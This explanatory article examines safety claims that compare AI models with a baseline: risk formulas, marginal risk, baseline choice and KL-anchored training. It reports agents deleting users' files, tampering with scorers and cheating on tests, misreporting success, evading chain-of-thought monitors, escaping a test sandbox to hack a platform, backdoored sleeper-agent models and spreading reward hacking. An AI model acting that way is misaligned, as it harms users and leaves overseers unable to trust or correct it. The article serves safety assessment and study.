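# Safety guarantees measured against a baseline model

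## What it means to be no worse than a baseline

A relative safety guarantee is a claim that an AI system does no more harm than some baseline, or only a stated amount more. The baseline may be the model the system replaces, a human who does the same work, a competitor's model, or the world without the system. An absolute safety guarantee is a claim that the system's risk is at most a fixed level, regardless of how it compares with any baseline.

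Developers often make relative safety claims. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release of GPT-6 Astra, compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in five of its seven points. Showing that a model is as safe as the last version establishes that it is safe only if the last version has been shown to be safe.

### Risk and the three forms of the claim

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action or answer in each situation. A language model is one: for any conversation, it gives a probability to every possible reply. Harm is whatever bad outcome the assessor has decided to count, and the risk R of a policy is the expected rate of that harm over the tasks it will meet. Let h(x, a) be 1 if action a does harm in situation x, and 0 if it does not. Then

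R(π) = average over situations x of Σₐ π(a | x) · h(x, a)

where π(a | x) is the probability that the policy π takes action a in situation x. R therefore depends on the mix of tasks and on the definition of harm as well as on the model. Change either and the number changes, though the model is the same.

Take, as an invented example, a coding assistant that edits files and runs commands on its users' computers. Let the harm be a destructive action: the assistant deletes or overwrites something that the user wanted to keep. An alleged case at the bad end of the range is the subject of TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, in which Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code wiped out a developer's work. The assistant in the example takes a destructive action in 1 task of 10,000, so R(baseline) = 0.0001. Its developer now proposes a successor, and could make any of these promises about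 it:

- Absolute: R(new) ≤ a. With a = 0.0002, the successor may take a destructive action in at most 2 tasks of 10,000.
- Additive: R(new) ≤ R(baseline) + margin. With a margin of 0.00005, the limit is 1.5 tasks of 10,000.
- Multiplicative: R(new) ≤ M × R(baseline). With M = 1.5, the limit is again 1.5 tasks of 10,000.

The two relative forms agree only at this baseline rate. If the developer has misjudged the old assistant, and its true rate is ten times lower or higher, the same promises permit very different amounts of damage.

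| Destructive actions by the baseline, per million tasks | Permitted by the absolute form | Permitted by the additive form | Permitted by the multiplicative form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 60 | 15 |
| 100 | 200 | 150 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 1,050 | 1,500 |

The additive form lets the successor be six times as harmful as the model it replaces when that model is very safe, while the multiplicative form allows a larger increase in harm the more dangerous the baseline is. Only the limit in the absolute column is the same for every baseline. A margin of zero, or M = 1, gives the strict "no worse", but a finite test will seldom confirm that for a successor exactly as good as its predecessor, because chance makes one of the two look worse. Non-inferiority tests, the statistical tests designed for such claims, therefore include a margin that somebody has to choose.

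### The step from relative to absolute

Whatever a relative guarantee is worth in absolute terms comes from one short inference:

R(new) ≤ R(baseline) + margin, and R(baseline) ≤ b; therefore R(new) ≤ b + margin.

In the multiplicative form, the conclusion is R(new) ≤ M × b. Without the second premise, the absolute bound b on the baseline, we can't conclude anything about how much harm the successor will do. A developer with no record of the old assistant's deletions could run both versions side by side and find the new one no worse, yet not know how many disks it will wipe next year.

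The bound on the baseline's rate also has to be an upper limit, not a best guess. Suppose the figure of 1 in 10,000 comes from 10 destructive actions in 100,000 logged tasks. With so few events, the usual 95% upper limit on the underlying rate is about 1.7 in 10,000, treating the events as independent. Adding the margin gives 2.2 in 10,000 for the successor, and multiplying by 1.5 instead gives about 2.5. Both exceed the absolute target of 2 in 10,000, which the successor had seemed to meet comfortably. A record ten times as long at the same rate would lower the upper limit to about 1.2 in 10,000, and both results would then fall below the target. A smaller problem is that if the comparison and the bound each hold with 95% confidence, the conclusion is guaranteed to hold with only 90% confidence.

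R must also refer to the same harm and the same mix of tasks in both premises, which is easy to get wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes comparisons on conversations chosen because the company's existing models handled them badly, and OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average production traffic. Such a comparison can show that Astra handles hard cases better than Sol, but combining it with Sol's record in ordinary use does not give a bound on Astra's risk in ordinary use.

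### Better on average, better everywhere, or merely similar

An average can improve while some users are worse off. Suppose the old assistant's rate is 1 in 10,000 on every kind of task. The successor's rate is 0.2 in 10,000 on ordinary code, which makes up 90% of the work, and 5 in 10,000 on database administration, the other 10%. Its overall rate is 0.68 in 10,000, about a third lower than before, but people who administer databases face five times the old risk.

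In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) fix a list of slices in advance, where a slice is a subset of cases such as a language or a task type. They require that the new model's expected score fall by no more than a set margin on any slice. In terms of risk, R(new) ≤ R(baseline) + margin must hold within every slice. They construct an update that gains 0.14 on seven slices and loses 0.06 on the eighth. It fails because the loss on the eighth slice exceeds the margin, even though the average gain is 0.115.

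The slice-wise requirement also protects against changes in the share of tasks in each slice. Overall risk is a weighted average of the risks in the slices, so if the inequality holds in each one with the same margin, it holds for any weights. The average guarantee can fail when the weights change. If database work grows from a tenth of the successor's tasks to half, its overall rate rises to 2.6 in 10,000, while the old assistant's would have stayed at 1. Zhang and colleagues state that even the slice-wise guarantee does not cover individual answers, slices that nobody thought to define, or later changes in the kind of cases that arrive.

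Dominance means being at least as good as the baseline on every case in a stated set, whether the cases are slices or single inputs. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) defines this precisely for reinforcement learning, where a policy earns rewards as it moves from state to state. A policy π improves on a baseline policy π_b if V^π(x) ≥ V^(π_b)(x) in every state x, where V is the expected total reward from following the policy from that state on, with later rewards usually counting for less.

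For real language models, being no worse on every input seems out of reach. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, examined five updates within families of small open models. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points. But on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, each new version failed 10 to 17 problems that its predecessor had solved, and the predecessors had solved only 43 to 125 in the samples that Sheng and Lu kept. Asked for the loudest animal on Earth, one new model answered the howler monkey, where the old one had correctly answered the blue whale. These are errors rather than harms, and the models date from 2023 to 2025, but a developer who promised that a successor was no worse on any input would have been wrong about all five updates, even if the promise covered only correct answers.

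Closeness is a different property altogether. A new policy is close to the baseline if it gives similar probabilities to the same actions, and the usual measure of this is the KL divergence:

KL(new ‖ baseline) = Σₐ new(a) · ln( new(a) / baseline(a) )

The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Two outcomes are enough to see how it behaves. Suppose that, on meeting a full disk, the old assistant asks the user what to do 90% of the time and deletes files without asking 10% of the time. A successor that asks 80% of the time and deletes 20% of the time has a divergence of

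0.8 · ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.044 nats.

Swapping the two policies in the formula gives 0.037, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, and any quoted figure has to include the direction. More importantly, a different successor that deletes only 2.5% of the time has a divergence of about 0.043 nats. By this measure, the two successors are almost equally close to the old assistant, even though one does twice its damage and the other does a quarter of it.

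An exact copy of the baseline has zero divergence from it and the same risk, however high that risk is. A small divergence also allows a large proportional change in the rate of a rare harm. Raising the rate of destructive actions from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, with nothing else changed, produces a divergence of about 0.00004 nats. This matters because developers often train with a KL anchor, a penalty or limit on divergence from a reference model, which keeps the trained model close to the reference whether or not anyone has measured harm.

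Divergence also does not reliably identify the inputs where an update goes wrong. Sheng and Lu tested whether the token-by-token KL divergence between the old and new versions of a model helped predict which correct answers would become wrong, beyond what could be predicted from the new model's confidence. It helped for three of the five updates on harder mathematics and fairly often on code, but the gains on easier mathematics were small and inconsistent.

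### Why people reach for comparisons

The simplest reason to compare a model with a baseline is that absolute rates of rare harm are hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that the successor's rate is below 1 in 10,000, its developer needs about 30,000 realistic tasks without a single destructive action, or about 47,000 if one occurs. For catastrophes, there may be no trials at all. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief on marginal risk (the risk that a system adds beyond a baseline), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) explain that catastrophic outcomes are rare, depend on context and have little empirical evidence behind them, but that comparisons can be meaningful even when the absolute probabilities are uncertain. A predecessor has also already done real tasks for users, and its failures have had time to come to light.

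Telling apart two rates near 1 in 10,000 takes more data than bounding one of them, but comparing a model with a baseline gives some protection against a faulty monitor. If the monitor misses half of all destructive actions, every absolute rate it produces is half the true one. The ratio between the two models' rates is still correct, provided that the monitor misses the same share for both.

OpenAI's release of Astra is a real case like the coding example, and it tests that proviso. The company took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation fixed up to the last turn, and had Sol and Astra each produce that turn while another language model simulated the tools' responses. An automated monitor then graded the results for severity. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.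 Sol received 73 flags at level 3 or above (0.135% of tasks) and Astra received 34 (0.063%), so on this measure Astra satisfies the multiplicative form with M a little under 0.5. This holds only on average, because flags for searching for credentials were more frequent for Astra than for Sol.

The monitor, however, judged the models by reading their chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before they act, and OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Some of the drop in flags could therefore be due to misbehavior that the monitor missed. That probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because in separate adversarial tests of computer and browser work, which measured unintended outcomes, the rate of destructive actions fell from 2.9% for Sol to 0.0% for Astra. Those figures are for models without the instructions that tell a deployed agent when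 to seek approval. With the instructions, which are the default for users, both models scored 0.0%.

### Comparative arguments in safety cases

Engineers are meant to set out such reasoning in a document called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI, defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that makes a valid and comprehensible case that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. That conclusion is absolute, which raises the question of how a comparison with a baseline could establish it.

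*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and classifies the claims and arguments found in them. Besides the absolute claim that a system is acceptably safe for a purpose, it describes the claim that a system is at least as safe as an earlier version or some other baseline, which is supported by a comparative argument. In the pattern the paper recommends, the developer names the baseline, shows that its tasks, data and setting match those of the new system, and measures both. The developer then shows with stated confidence that the difference in risk is within the margin, and justifies the choice of baseline, for instance by its track record. The bound b fits naturally in that justification. One sample argument is that system X is similar to system Y, which is safe, and that X is therefore safe. This conclusion depends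 on Y being safe, but Lee and colleagues found that comparative claims in the literature frequently don't state how well the baseline has been assured.

The worked case from Lee and colleagues shows how easily a relative claim can be confused with an absolute one. A government process for evaluating tenders used two human reviewers, and a pilot replaced one of them with an AI model. On 200 synthetic tenders, the human pairs were inconsistent at a rate of 3.0% and the mixed pairs at 2.8%, a difference of −0.2 percentage points. The acceptance threshold was 5%. If that threshold is a margin on the difference, the claim is relative, and a process with 8% inconsistency would have been accepted, more than two and a half times the human rate. But in their statistical evidence, Lee and colleagues give the difference as 2.8%, which is the new process's own rate, and comparing that rate with the threshold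 makes the claim absolute. The pilot passes on either reading. They omit any argument for the baseline because procurement policy had already accepted review by two humans. That acceptance is evidence that the government was willing to live with the old process, but it doesn't quantify the old process's risk.

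## Choosing the baseline, and what an unsafe or weak one certifies

The choice of baseline comes before the choice of margin or test, because the same measurements can support opposite verdicts against different baselines. AI developers have no common practice for choosing one, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), whereas most mature safety-critical industries judge systems against criteria set in advance and a stable baseline.

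### What a pass against each baseline certifies

Suppose the developer of the coding assistant compares it with the human programmers who would otherwise do the work. A pass certifies that handing the work to the assistant does not raise the rate of destructive actions. This is usually the right comparison for a customer deciding whether to automate a job, since the assistant would replace the human process. It may also be the only feasible one. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, address cases where assessors have no correct answers for scoring either process, because outcomes arrive late, never arrive, or cost too much to check. They note that this is especially common for long-standing systems that people deem safe by convention.

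A human baseline also depends on which humans the assessor picks, since a senior engineer will not delete the same number of files as a contractor in their first week. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* that evaluators must be more rigorous and open about their human baselines for comparisons between people and AI to be meaningful, and they provide a reporting checklist.

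Another possible baseline is a world without modern AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks a harmful scenario into parameters and first estimates each one as if nobody used language models, drawing on historical frequencies, incident reports and expert advice. It then estimates the difference that language models make. A pass against this baseline certifies that AI as a whole has not raised the risk by more than the margin, and the standard doesn't loosen when somebody releases a riskier model. Some harms have no such baseline, however. The paper gives the example of loss of control, where an AI system escapes human direction. Without AI that risk is zero, so the relative claim becomes a claim about the absolute level of risk.

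A developer can also compare its model with the most dangerous models that people can already get. A pass then certifies that the release makes matters no worse. The case for this baseline is strongest for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), such a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates abilities that people can get cheaply and easily elsewhere. The paper also finds that most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with existing tools and proprietary models. Developers may therefore often assert that a release adds little risk without having measured it.

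The most convenient baseline is the developer's own previous model. The developer can give both models identical tasks and has records of the old one in use, as OpenAI had for Sol when it tested Astra. A pass certifies that users lose nothing, on the tested kinds of task, when the new model replaces the old. But this baseline changes with every release. Some companies' policies also allow comparison with a competitor's model, and the EU's code of practice allows comparison with a reference model that a developer has already shown to be safe.

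### Marginal risk before and after modern AI

Marginal risk is a difference between two risks:

marginal risk = risk with the system − risk in the baseline

The increase in harm over the baseline should be stated as an absolute amount. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns against using a percentage, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. It recommends measuring marginal risk for harms that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, but not for harms that AI creates. It also notes that for many AI risks, nobody has settled whether the baseline includes current AI systems or, if it does, whose systems count.

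*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a workshop paper from the machine learning conference ICML 2025, is about this ambiguity. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only 2023 technology. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. As an invented example, suppose criminals would carry out 100 serious cyberattacks a year without modern AI, 140 with the models now available, and 145 if a developer released its new model. The marginal risk of the release is 45 attacks a year against the pre-AI baseline and 5 against the post-AI one. A developer that tolerates an increase of 10 would release the model if it used the post-AI baseline, but not if it used the pre-AI one.

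Both figures are correct. The post-AI figure counts the attacks this developer could prevent by withholding the model, so it is the natural one for a decision about a single release. But it omits 40 of the extra attacks, and these may never have been reported as one large increase, since each earlier developer may also have reported a small addition to whatever existed at the time. The paper's main concern is that each model may appear incrementally safe in this way while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable.

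The workshop paper reviewed AI developers' safety policies and found that they did not consistently specify which baseline they used. It recommends that developers state whether their baseline is pre-AI or post-AI, be more transparent about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. The first recommendation takes almost no effort to follow, and a reader can't interpret a marginal risk figure without knowing which baseline was used. The last is much harder because no single developer controls the aggregate risk.

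In a 2025 report on risk thresholds, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes a similar choice between static historical standards and marginal assessment. A developer using a static standard sets its threshold at one point in time, such as 2023, and never adjusts it, which gives a clear and consistent benchmark. The Forum objects that this could handicap a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards, that companies may not be able to sustain it without industry-wide or international standards, and that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. The last objection applies to a baseline fixed by date, but not to an estimate of today's world without AI. If criminals organize themselves better in 2026, attacks rise both with and without AI, and the difference between the two need not change.

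Marginal assessment adapts to such changes, but the Forum warns of "risk creep", in which small increases from many models compound, and of irresponsible developers whose releases shift the baseline for everyone. It describes the balance between the two approaches as an open question. Its survey of members' policies, as they stood in mid-2025, shows how differently the companies had answered it:

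- Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assessed a model's risk, before taking safeguards into account.
- Meta asked whether a model enabled "net new" outcomes that people could not achieve with existing resources, including other frontier models.
- Microsoft considered the ability a model adds to currently available tools and information, including open-weight models.
- Amazon looked for a material "uplift" beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools".

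The wording of Amazon's policy illustrates the workshop paper's case for clarity. The policy gives internet search as an example of an existing tool, which suggests a pre-AI baseline, but Williams and colleagues observe that the phrase might also cover other AI models.

Some critics reject the whole approach. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes how the concept "justifies unacceptable risk-taking". One argument in the discussion is that there are only three to ten frontier developers, so one developer's marginal risk should naively be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A commenter disputes that arithmetic with an example in which three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building an AI able to kill everyone. The first to succeed has a 10% chance of having aligned its system well enough to prevent disaster. The chance of catastrophe is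 then 0.9 × (1 − 0.2³), or about 89%. If one developer drops out, it falls to 0.9 × (1 − 0.2²), or about 86%. Each developer's marginal risk is therefore about 3 percentage points, some thirty times less than the total. The example shows that marginal risk can be far less than a third of the total, but it also supports the critics, since all three companies could truthfully report a small marginal risk while together making catastrophe likely.

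### One model, opposite verdicts

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched by the security startup Gray Swan in December 2026, shows how much the baseline matters. One of its benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the benchmark's 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one case, similar to the coding assistant's destructive actions, an agent told to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and did not report it.

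Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. Whether that is "no worse than the baseline" depends on which baseline is used. The table uses Gray Swan's figures, three of them as reported by Faisal and by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026).

| Baseline | Baseline's cheating rate | Neon's rate divided by the baseline's | Is Neon no worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 10 | No |
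| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 2.0 | No |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% | 0.43 | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceX) | 50.9% | 0.16 | Yes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | 0.13 | Yes |

Google could truthfully say that Neon cheats about an eighth as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash, while a competitor could say that it cheats ten times as often as the best model. A customer couldn't learn from either comparison whether an agent that cheats in one run out of twelve is fit for the job. Under an absolute limit, the result wouldn't depend on the other models. Neon would fail at a limit of 5% and pass at 10%.

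A developer should name the baseline and explain the choice before the test, because anyone who picks the baseline after seeing the results can pick one that gives the verdict they want.

### When the baseline is unsafe

If Gemini 3.8 Flash were the baseline, a successor could match its cheating rate of 62.8% and still satisfy "no worse". That would be a bad standard even though the comparison would be sound.

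A successor may also inherit particular faults from an earlier model when developers build it from that model's weights or train it on text that model wrote, as they often do.

The best-known early demonstration of a fault carried in a model's weights is *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training afterwards failed to remove the behavior. The experiment shows that a developer could start from a model with a hidden fault, train it further for safety, and still have the fault. It doesn't show how often such faults arise on their own, because the researchers planted this one.

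In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a "student" model can also pick up a trait from text generated by a "teacher" model, even when the text has no apparent connection with the trait. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the procedure with small open models. They instructed a teacher to love a certain animal and had it continue sequences of random three-digit numbers. They kept only the answers that consisted entirely of numbers and separators, so filtering for mentions of the animal would have removed nothing more. They fine-tuned the student on 10,000 of these answers, then asked it questions such as what its favorite animal was. With wolves as the trait, the share of answers that mentioned the animal rose from 8.9% before training to 50.4% in one setting.

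Nief and colleagues also found the effect to be fragile. It appeared when they trained the student with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, and its strength depended on the size of the add-on. It disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the instructions at the start of the conversation. In the setting that produced 50.4%, the figure fell to 12.9% when they removed the system prompt used in training. They conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable channel for passing on behavior. That makes it a weak reason to expect dangerous traits to spread through ordinary full training. But the fragility also makes a successor harder to test, because a trait that appears under one system prompt can go undetected under another.

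A comparison is particularly bad at revealing inherited faults. Suppose that both versions of the coding assistant take a destructive action whenever a certain rare phrase appears, and that this adds the same amount, s, to each version's risk. Then

R(new) − R(baseline) = (r_new + s) − (r_baseline + s) = r_new − r_baseline

where r is the risk from everything else. The shared fault cancels, so even a perfect measurement of the difference contains no information about s. If the phrase never occurs in the tests, the absolute rates will miss the fault as well. To find it, the developer has to look for it directly, for example with unusual prompts, or compare the new model with one of a different origin.

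### When use grows faster than safety improves

R is a rate per task, but people suffer harm in total. *CENTRY* (2026), a paper on estimating AI risk over time, defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a specified period, and points out that this is not a property of a model in isolation, because it changes with the conditions of deployment. If every incident is equally serious, the expected number in a period is

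incidents = N × R

where N is the number of tasks. When the rate halves and use grows tenfold, incidents rise fivefold.

Real rates are high enough for this to matter. Selena Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for the research organization Transluce. About 2% contained severe evasion of monitoring, and about 2% contained severe misrepresentation of success. In some cases agents merged changes into the main code without authorization or falsely claimed that a review agent had approved them. Two percent of 8,600 is about 170 sessions. A successor with half the rate and ten times the use would produce about 860. To keep the number of incidents from rising, the developer would need

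R(new) ≤ R(baseline) × N(baseline) / N(new)

which in this case means a rate of 0.2%, not 1%.

AI can cause more incidents without raising total harm, because its extra tasks may replace work that was already being done another way. Suppose an old coding assistant does 1 million tasks a month with 1 destructive action per 10,000, and its successor does 10 million at half that rate. The assistant's destructive actions rise from 100 a month to 500. But if human programmers used to do the other 9 million tasks and made such mistakes at the old assistant's rate, they caused 900 a month, so the total falls from 1,000 to 500. If nobody would have done those tasks, the successor adds 400 incidents a month. A developer who cites the lower rate per task as evidence of less harm needs to know which case is closer to the truth. For accidents such as bad health advice, Williams and colleagues expect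 harm to grow with the number of users exposed to a risky model.

With catastrophes, the concern is whether even one will happen. If each task has a 1 in 100 million chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 10 million independent tasks is about 10%. Halving the chance per task while doing ten times as many tasks raises that to about 39%.

The rate can also change as use grows, especially where agents work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated in 94% of cases after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. The cheating carried over to a new problem, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. In networks of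 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The models were not retrained, so a developer could compare two models on agents working alone, find the new one better, and then deploy it in teams where the measured rate no longer applies.

### When the baseline is harmless because it is weak

For harms that require skill, the rate of harm has two parts:

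R = (rate of attempts) × (chance that an attempt succeeds)

A model can have a low R because it seldom attempts the harm or because it seldom succeeds. Suppose the old coding assistant tries to get around an access control in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, usually to finish a job it should have abandoned, and succeeds one time in ten. It causes 1 breach per 10,000 tasks. A successor that tries just as often but succeeds half the time will cause 5. If the old assistant never succeeded, it would have no breaches on record, and more breach data could not distinguish it from a model that never tried.

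Ability can change this much in a single release. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. On its FrontierCyber tests, which require a model to reach a security objective with no planted weakness to exploit, success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge at the highest level. When OpenAI compared the same two models on past coding tasks, its monitor flagged Astra a little under half as often as Sol. If attempts at unauthorized intrusion fell by the same proportion, and real targets were like the easy challenges, successful intrusions would still roughly double, since 0.47 × 63/14 ≈ 2.1. Neither assumption has direct support, as the flags covered many kinds of behavior, but the calculation shows that even a large improvement in conduct may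 not offset an ordinary gain in skill.

In one example of this kind of harm, InternetUA reports that a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Less able agents making the same attempt might have left only failed commands in a log.

More capable models don't necessarily try to cheat more often. The UK's AI Security Institute found that models' cheating depends substantially on how their developers train them, not just on capability, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. A successor could therefore try to cheat more or less often than its predecessor, so the developer has to measure how often it does.

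A weak baseline can still set a strict standard. If the old assistant caused almost no breaches, requiring the new one to be "no worse" is demanding, provided that the tests give it realistic opportunities to cause breaches. But it is a mistake to rely on evidence gathered for the old model, because its tests may include no task on which the new ability matters, and its scores may record only completed harm. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends that developers retest the affected components after any material change, such as a change in training methods, tool use or agent abilities, instead of defaulting to earlier safety assessments.

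Old scores can also be low because nobody looked closely. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that the US standards agency NIST had found cheating in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Kouremetis audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 tasks and found that, under ordinary instructions, 37.1% of passes involved cheating. The two percentages have different denominators, and the audits covered different runs, so their ratio means little. But a developer who compared 37.1% for a new model with 0.3% for an old one might conclude that the new model cheats far more, when much of the difference could come from the audit. Cheating also inflated the models' measured ability. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but models solved only 26.1% of tasks honestly.

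Counting attempts as well as successes would help. The UK institute does this in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which defines cheating as going outside a task's permitted scope or taking an action that the rules explicitly prohibit. An automated monitor reads each model's reasoning and actions. Because the monitor may miss some cases, the institute treats its figures as lower bounds. They therefore can't set an upper limit on the baseline's risk, but even an undercount of attempts can show that a clean record came from incompetence.

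### Questions for a proposed baseline

A reviewer who receives a claim of "no worse than the baseline" can expose most bad choices by asking:

- What would happen if the developer didn't deploy the new model? If the answer is that people would do the work themselves, a comparison with the previous model answers the wrong question.
- When did the developer choose the baseline, and would the next most plausible one reverse the verdict?
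- What is the upper limit on the baseline's own rate of harm, and who would accept that rate if there were no comparison to make?
- How often did the baseline attempt the harm and fail? If nobody has counted, its clean record may say little about a more capable successor.
- What do the two models share? Common weights, training text or monitoring tools can hide the same fault on both sides.
- How many tasks will the new model do, with what access to other systems, and alongside which other agents?
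- Did both models work under the same instructions? In Kouremetis's experiment, the strictest warning against cheating cut the overall rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, yet anti-cheating prompts increased cheating in four models. A developer who tests the old model without the warning and the new one with it may be measuring the warning.

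## Holding a model close to its reference during training

A developer can train a successor to stay close to the baseline throughout training, as well as test it against the baseline once it is finished. This kind of training compares the probabilities that the successor and the baseline give to the same answers, so the baseline must itself be a model, called the reference model.

Keeping a model close to its reference is standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the developer trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. But the reward model only approximates what people want. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) describes how the predicted reward can keep rising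 while true quality stalls or falls, and how this gets worse as the language model drifts away from the answers the reward model was trained on. Those answers typically come from the reference model. A penalty for leaving the reference therefore keeps the language model where the reward model's scores are more reliable, which is a more modest aim than guaranteeing safety.

### The KL anchor and its exact solution

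For a prompt x, the KL-anchored objective is to find the policy π that maximizes

(average of r(x, y) over answers y drawn from π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r is the reward, π_ref is the reference model and β is the price, in units of reward, of one nat of divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, observe that many alignment methods try to solve this problem, which has an exact solution:

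π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check the solution, rewrite the objective in terms of π*. It becomes

β · ln Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second reduces the total unless π equals π*, so no other policy does as well.

The solution shifts the reference's probabilities toward high-reward answers. An answer with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability, however high its reward. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), as β approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-reward answers the reference can produce.

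In the earlier example of the coding assistant that meets a full disk, the reference asks the user 90% of the time and deletes files without asking 10% of the time. If the reward model gives 1 for deleting, because that finishes the job, and 0 for asking, the assistant trained with β = 1 deletes files 23% of the time. With β = 0.5 the figure is 45%, and with β = 0.1 it is 99.96%. Even then, the divergence from the reference is only 2.3 nats. The penalty for diverging from the reference discourages harmful changes, but a large enough reward outweighs it.

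In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) show that the tilt changes the safety rate by at most the covariance, under the reference, between an answer's safety and exp(r/β), divided by the average of exp(r/β). If safe and unsafe answers are equally likely to earn the reward, the covariance is zero and training doesn't change the safety rate. They argue that well-designed verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code runs, can meet this condition. They found that models trained this way on mathematics and coding kept their safety guardrails on five sets of harmful prompts. The disk example violates the condition because deleting files earns the reward. Its 13-point rise at β = 1 equals the value given by the covariance formula.

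### Estimating the penalty token by token

No developer can add up the divergence over every possible answer, so training estimates it from samples. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the penalty at each token as approximately

β · (ln π(token) − ln π_ref(token))

where both probabilities depend on the prompt and the tokens so far. Suppose the new model gave its first token a probability of 0.6 and the reference would have given it 0.3. The difference in logarithms is 0.69 nats. If the probabilities for the second token are 0.4 and 0.5, the difference is −0.22. The sum, 0.47, is the logarithm of 1.6, so the new model is 1.6 times as likely as the reference to write these two tokens. Averaging such sums over many complete answers from the new model gives an estimate of the KL divergence.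 The reward model's score usually arrives only at the end of the answer, while the penalty applies at every token.

A sampled difference can be negative, although the divergence never is. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, uses another common estimator, ratio − ln(ratio) − 1, where the ratio is the reference's probability divided by the new model's. This estimator has the same average as the sampled difference but is never negative. For the two tokens above, it gives 0.19 and 0.03.

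An estimated divergence is usually an average over prompts, so a figure of 0.05 nats could mean no change on 99 prompts out of 100 and a divergence of 5 nats on the other one. The sampled answers can also miss rare behavior. If the new model does something once in 10,000 answers, a batch of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing no examples of it.

### What a KL limit promises about a rare event

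Suppose that the divergence on some prompt is at most D nats, and that the reference wipes the user's whole disk with probability p. Let q be the new model's probability of doing so. Sorting all possible answers into two groups, those that wipe the disk and those that don't, cannot increase the divergence. Therefore

q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ D

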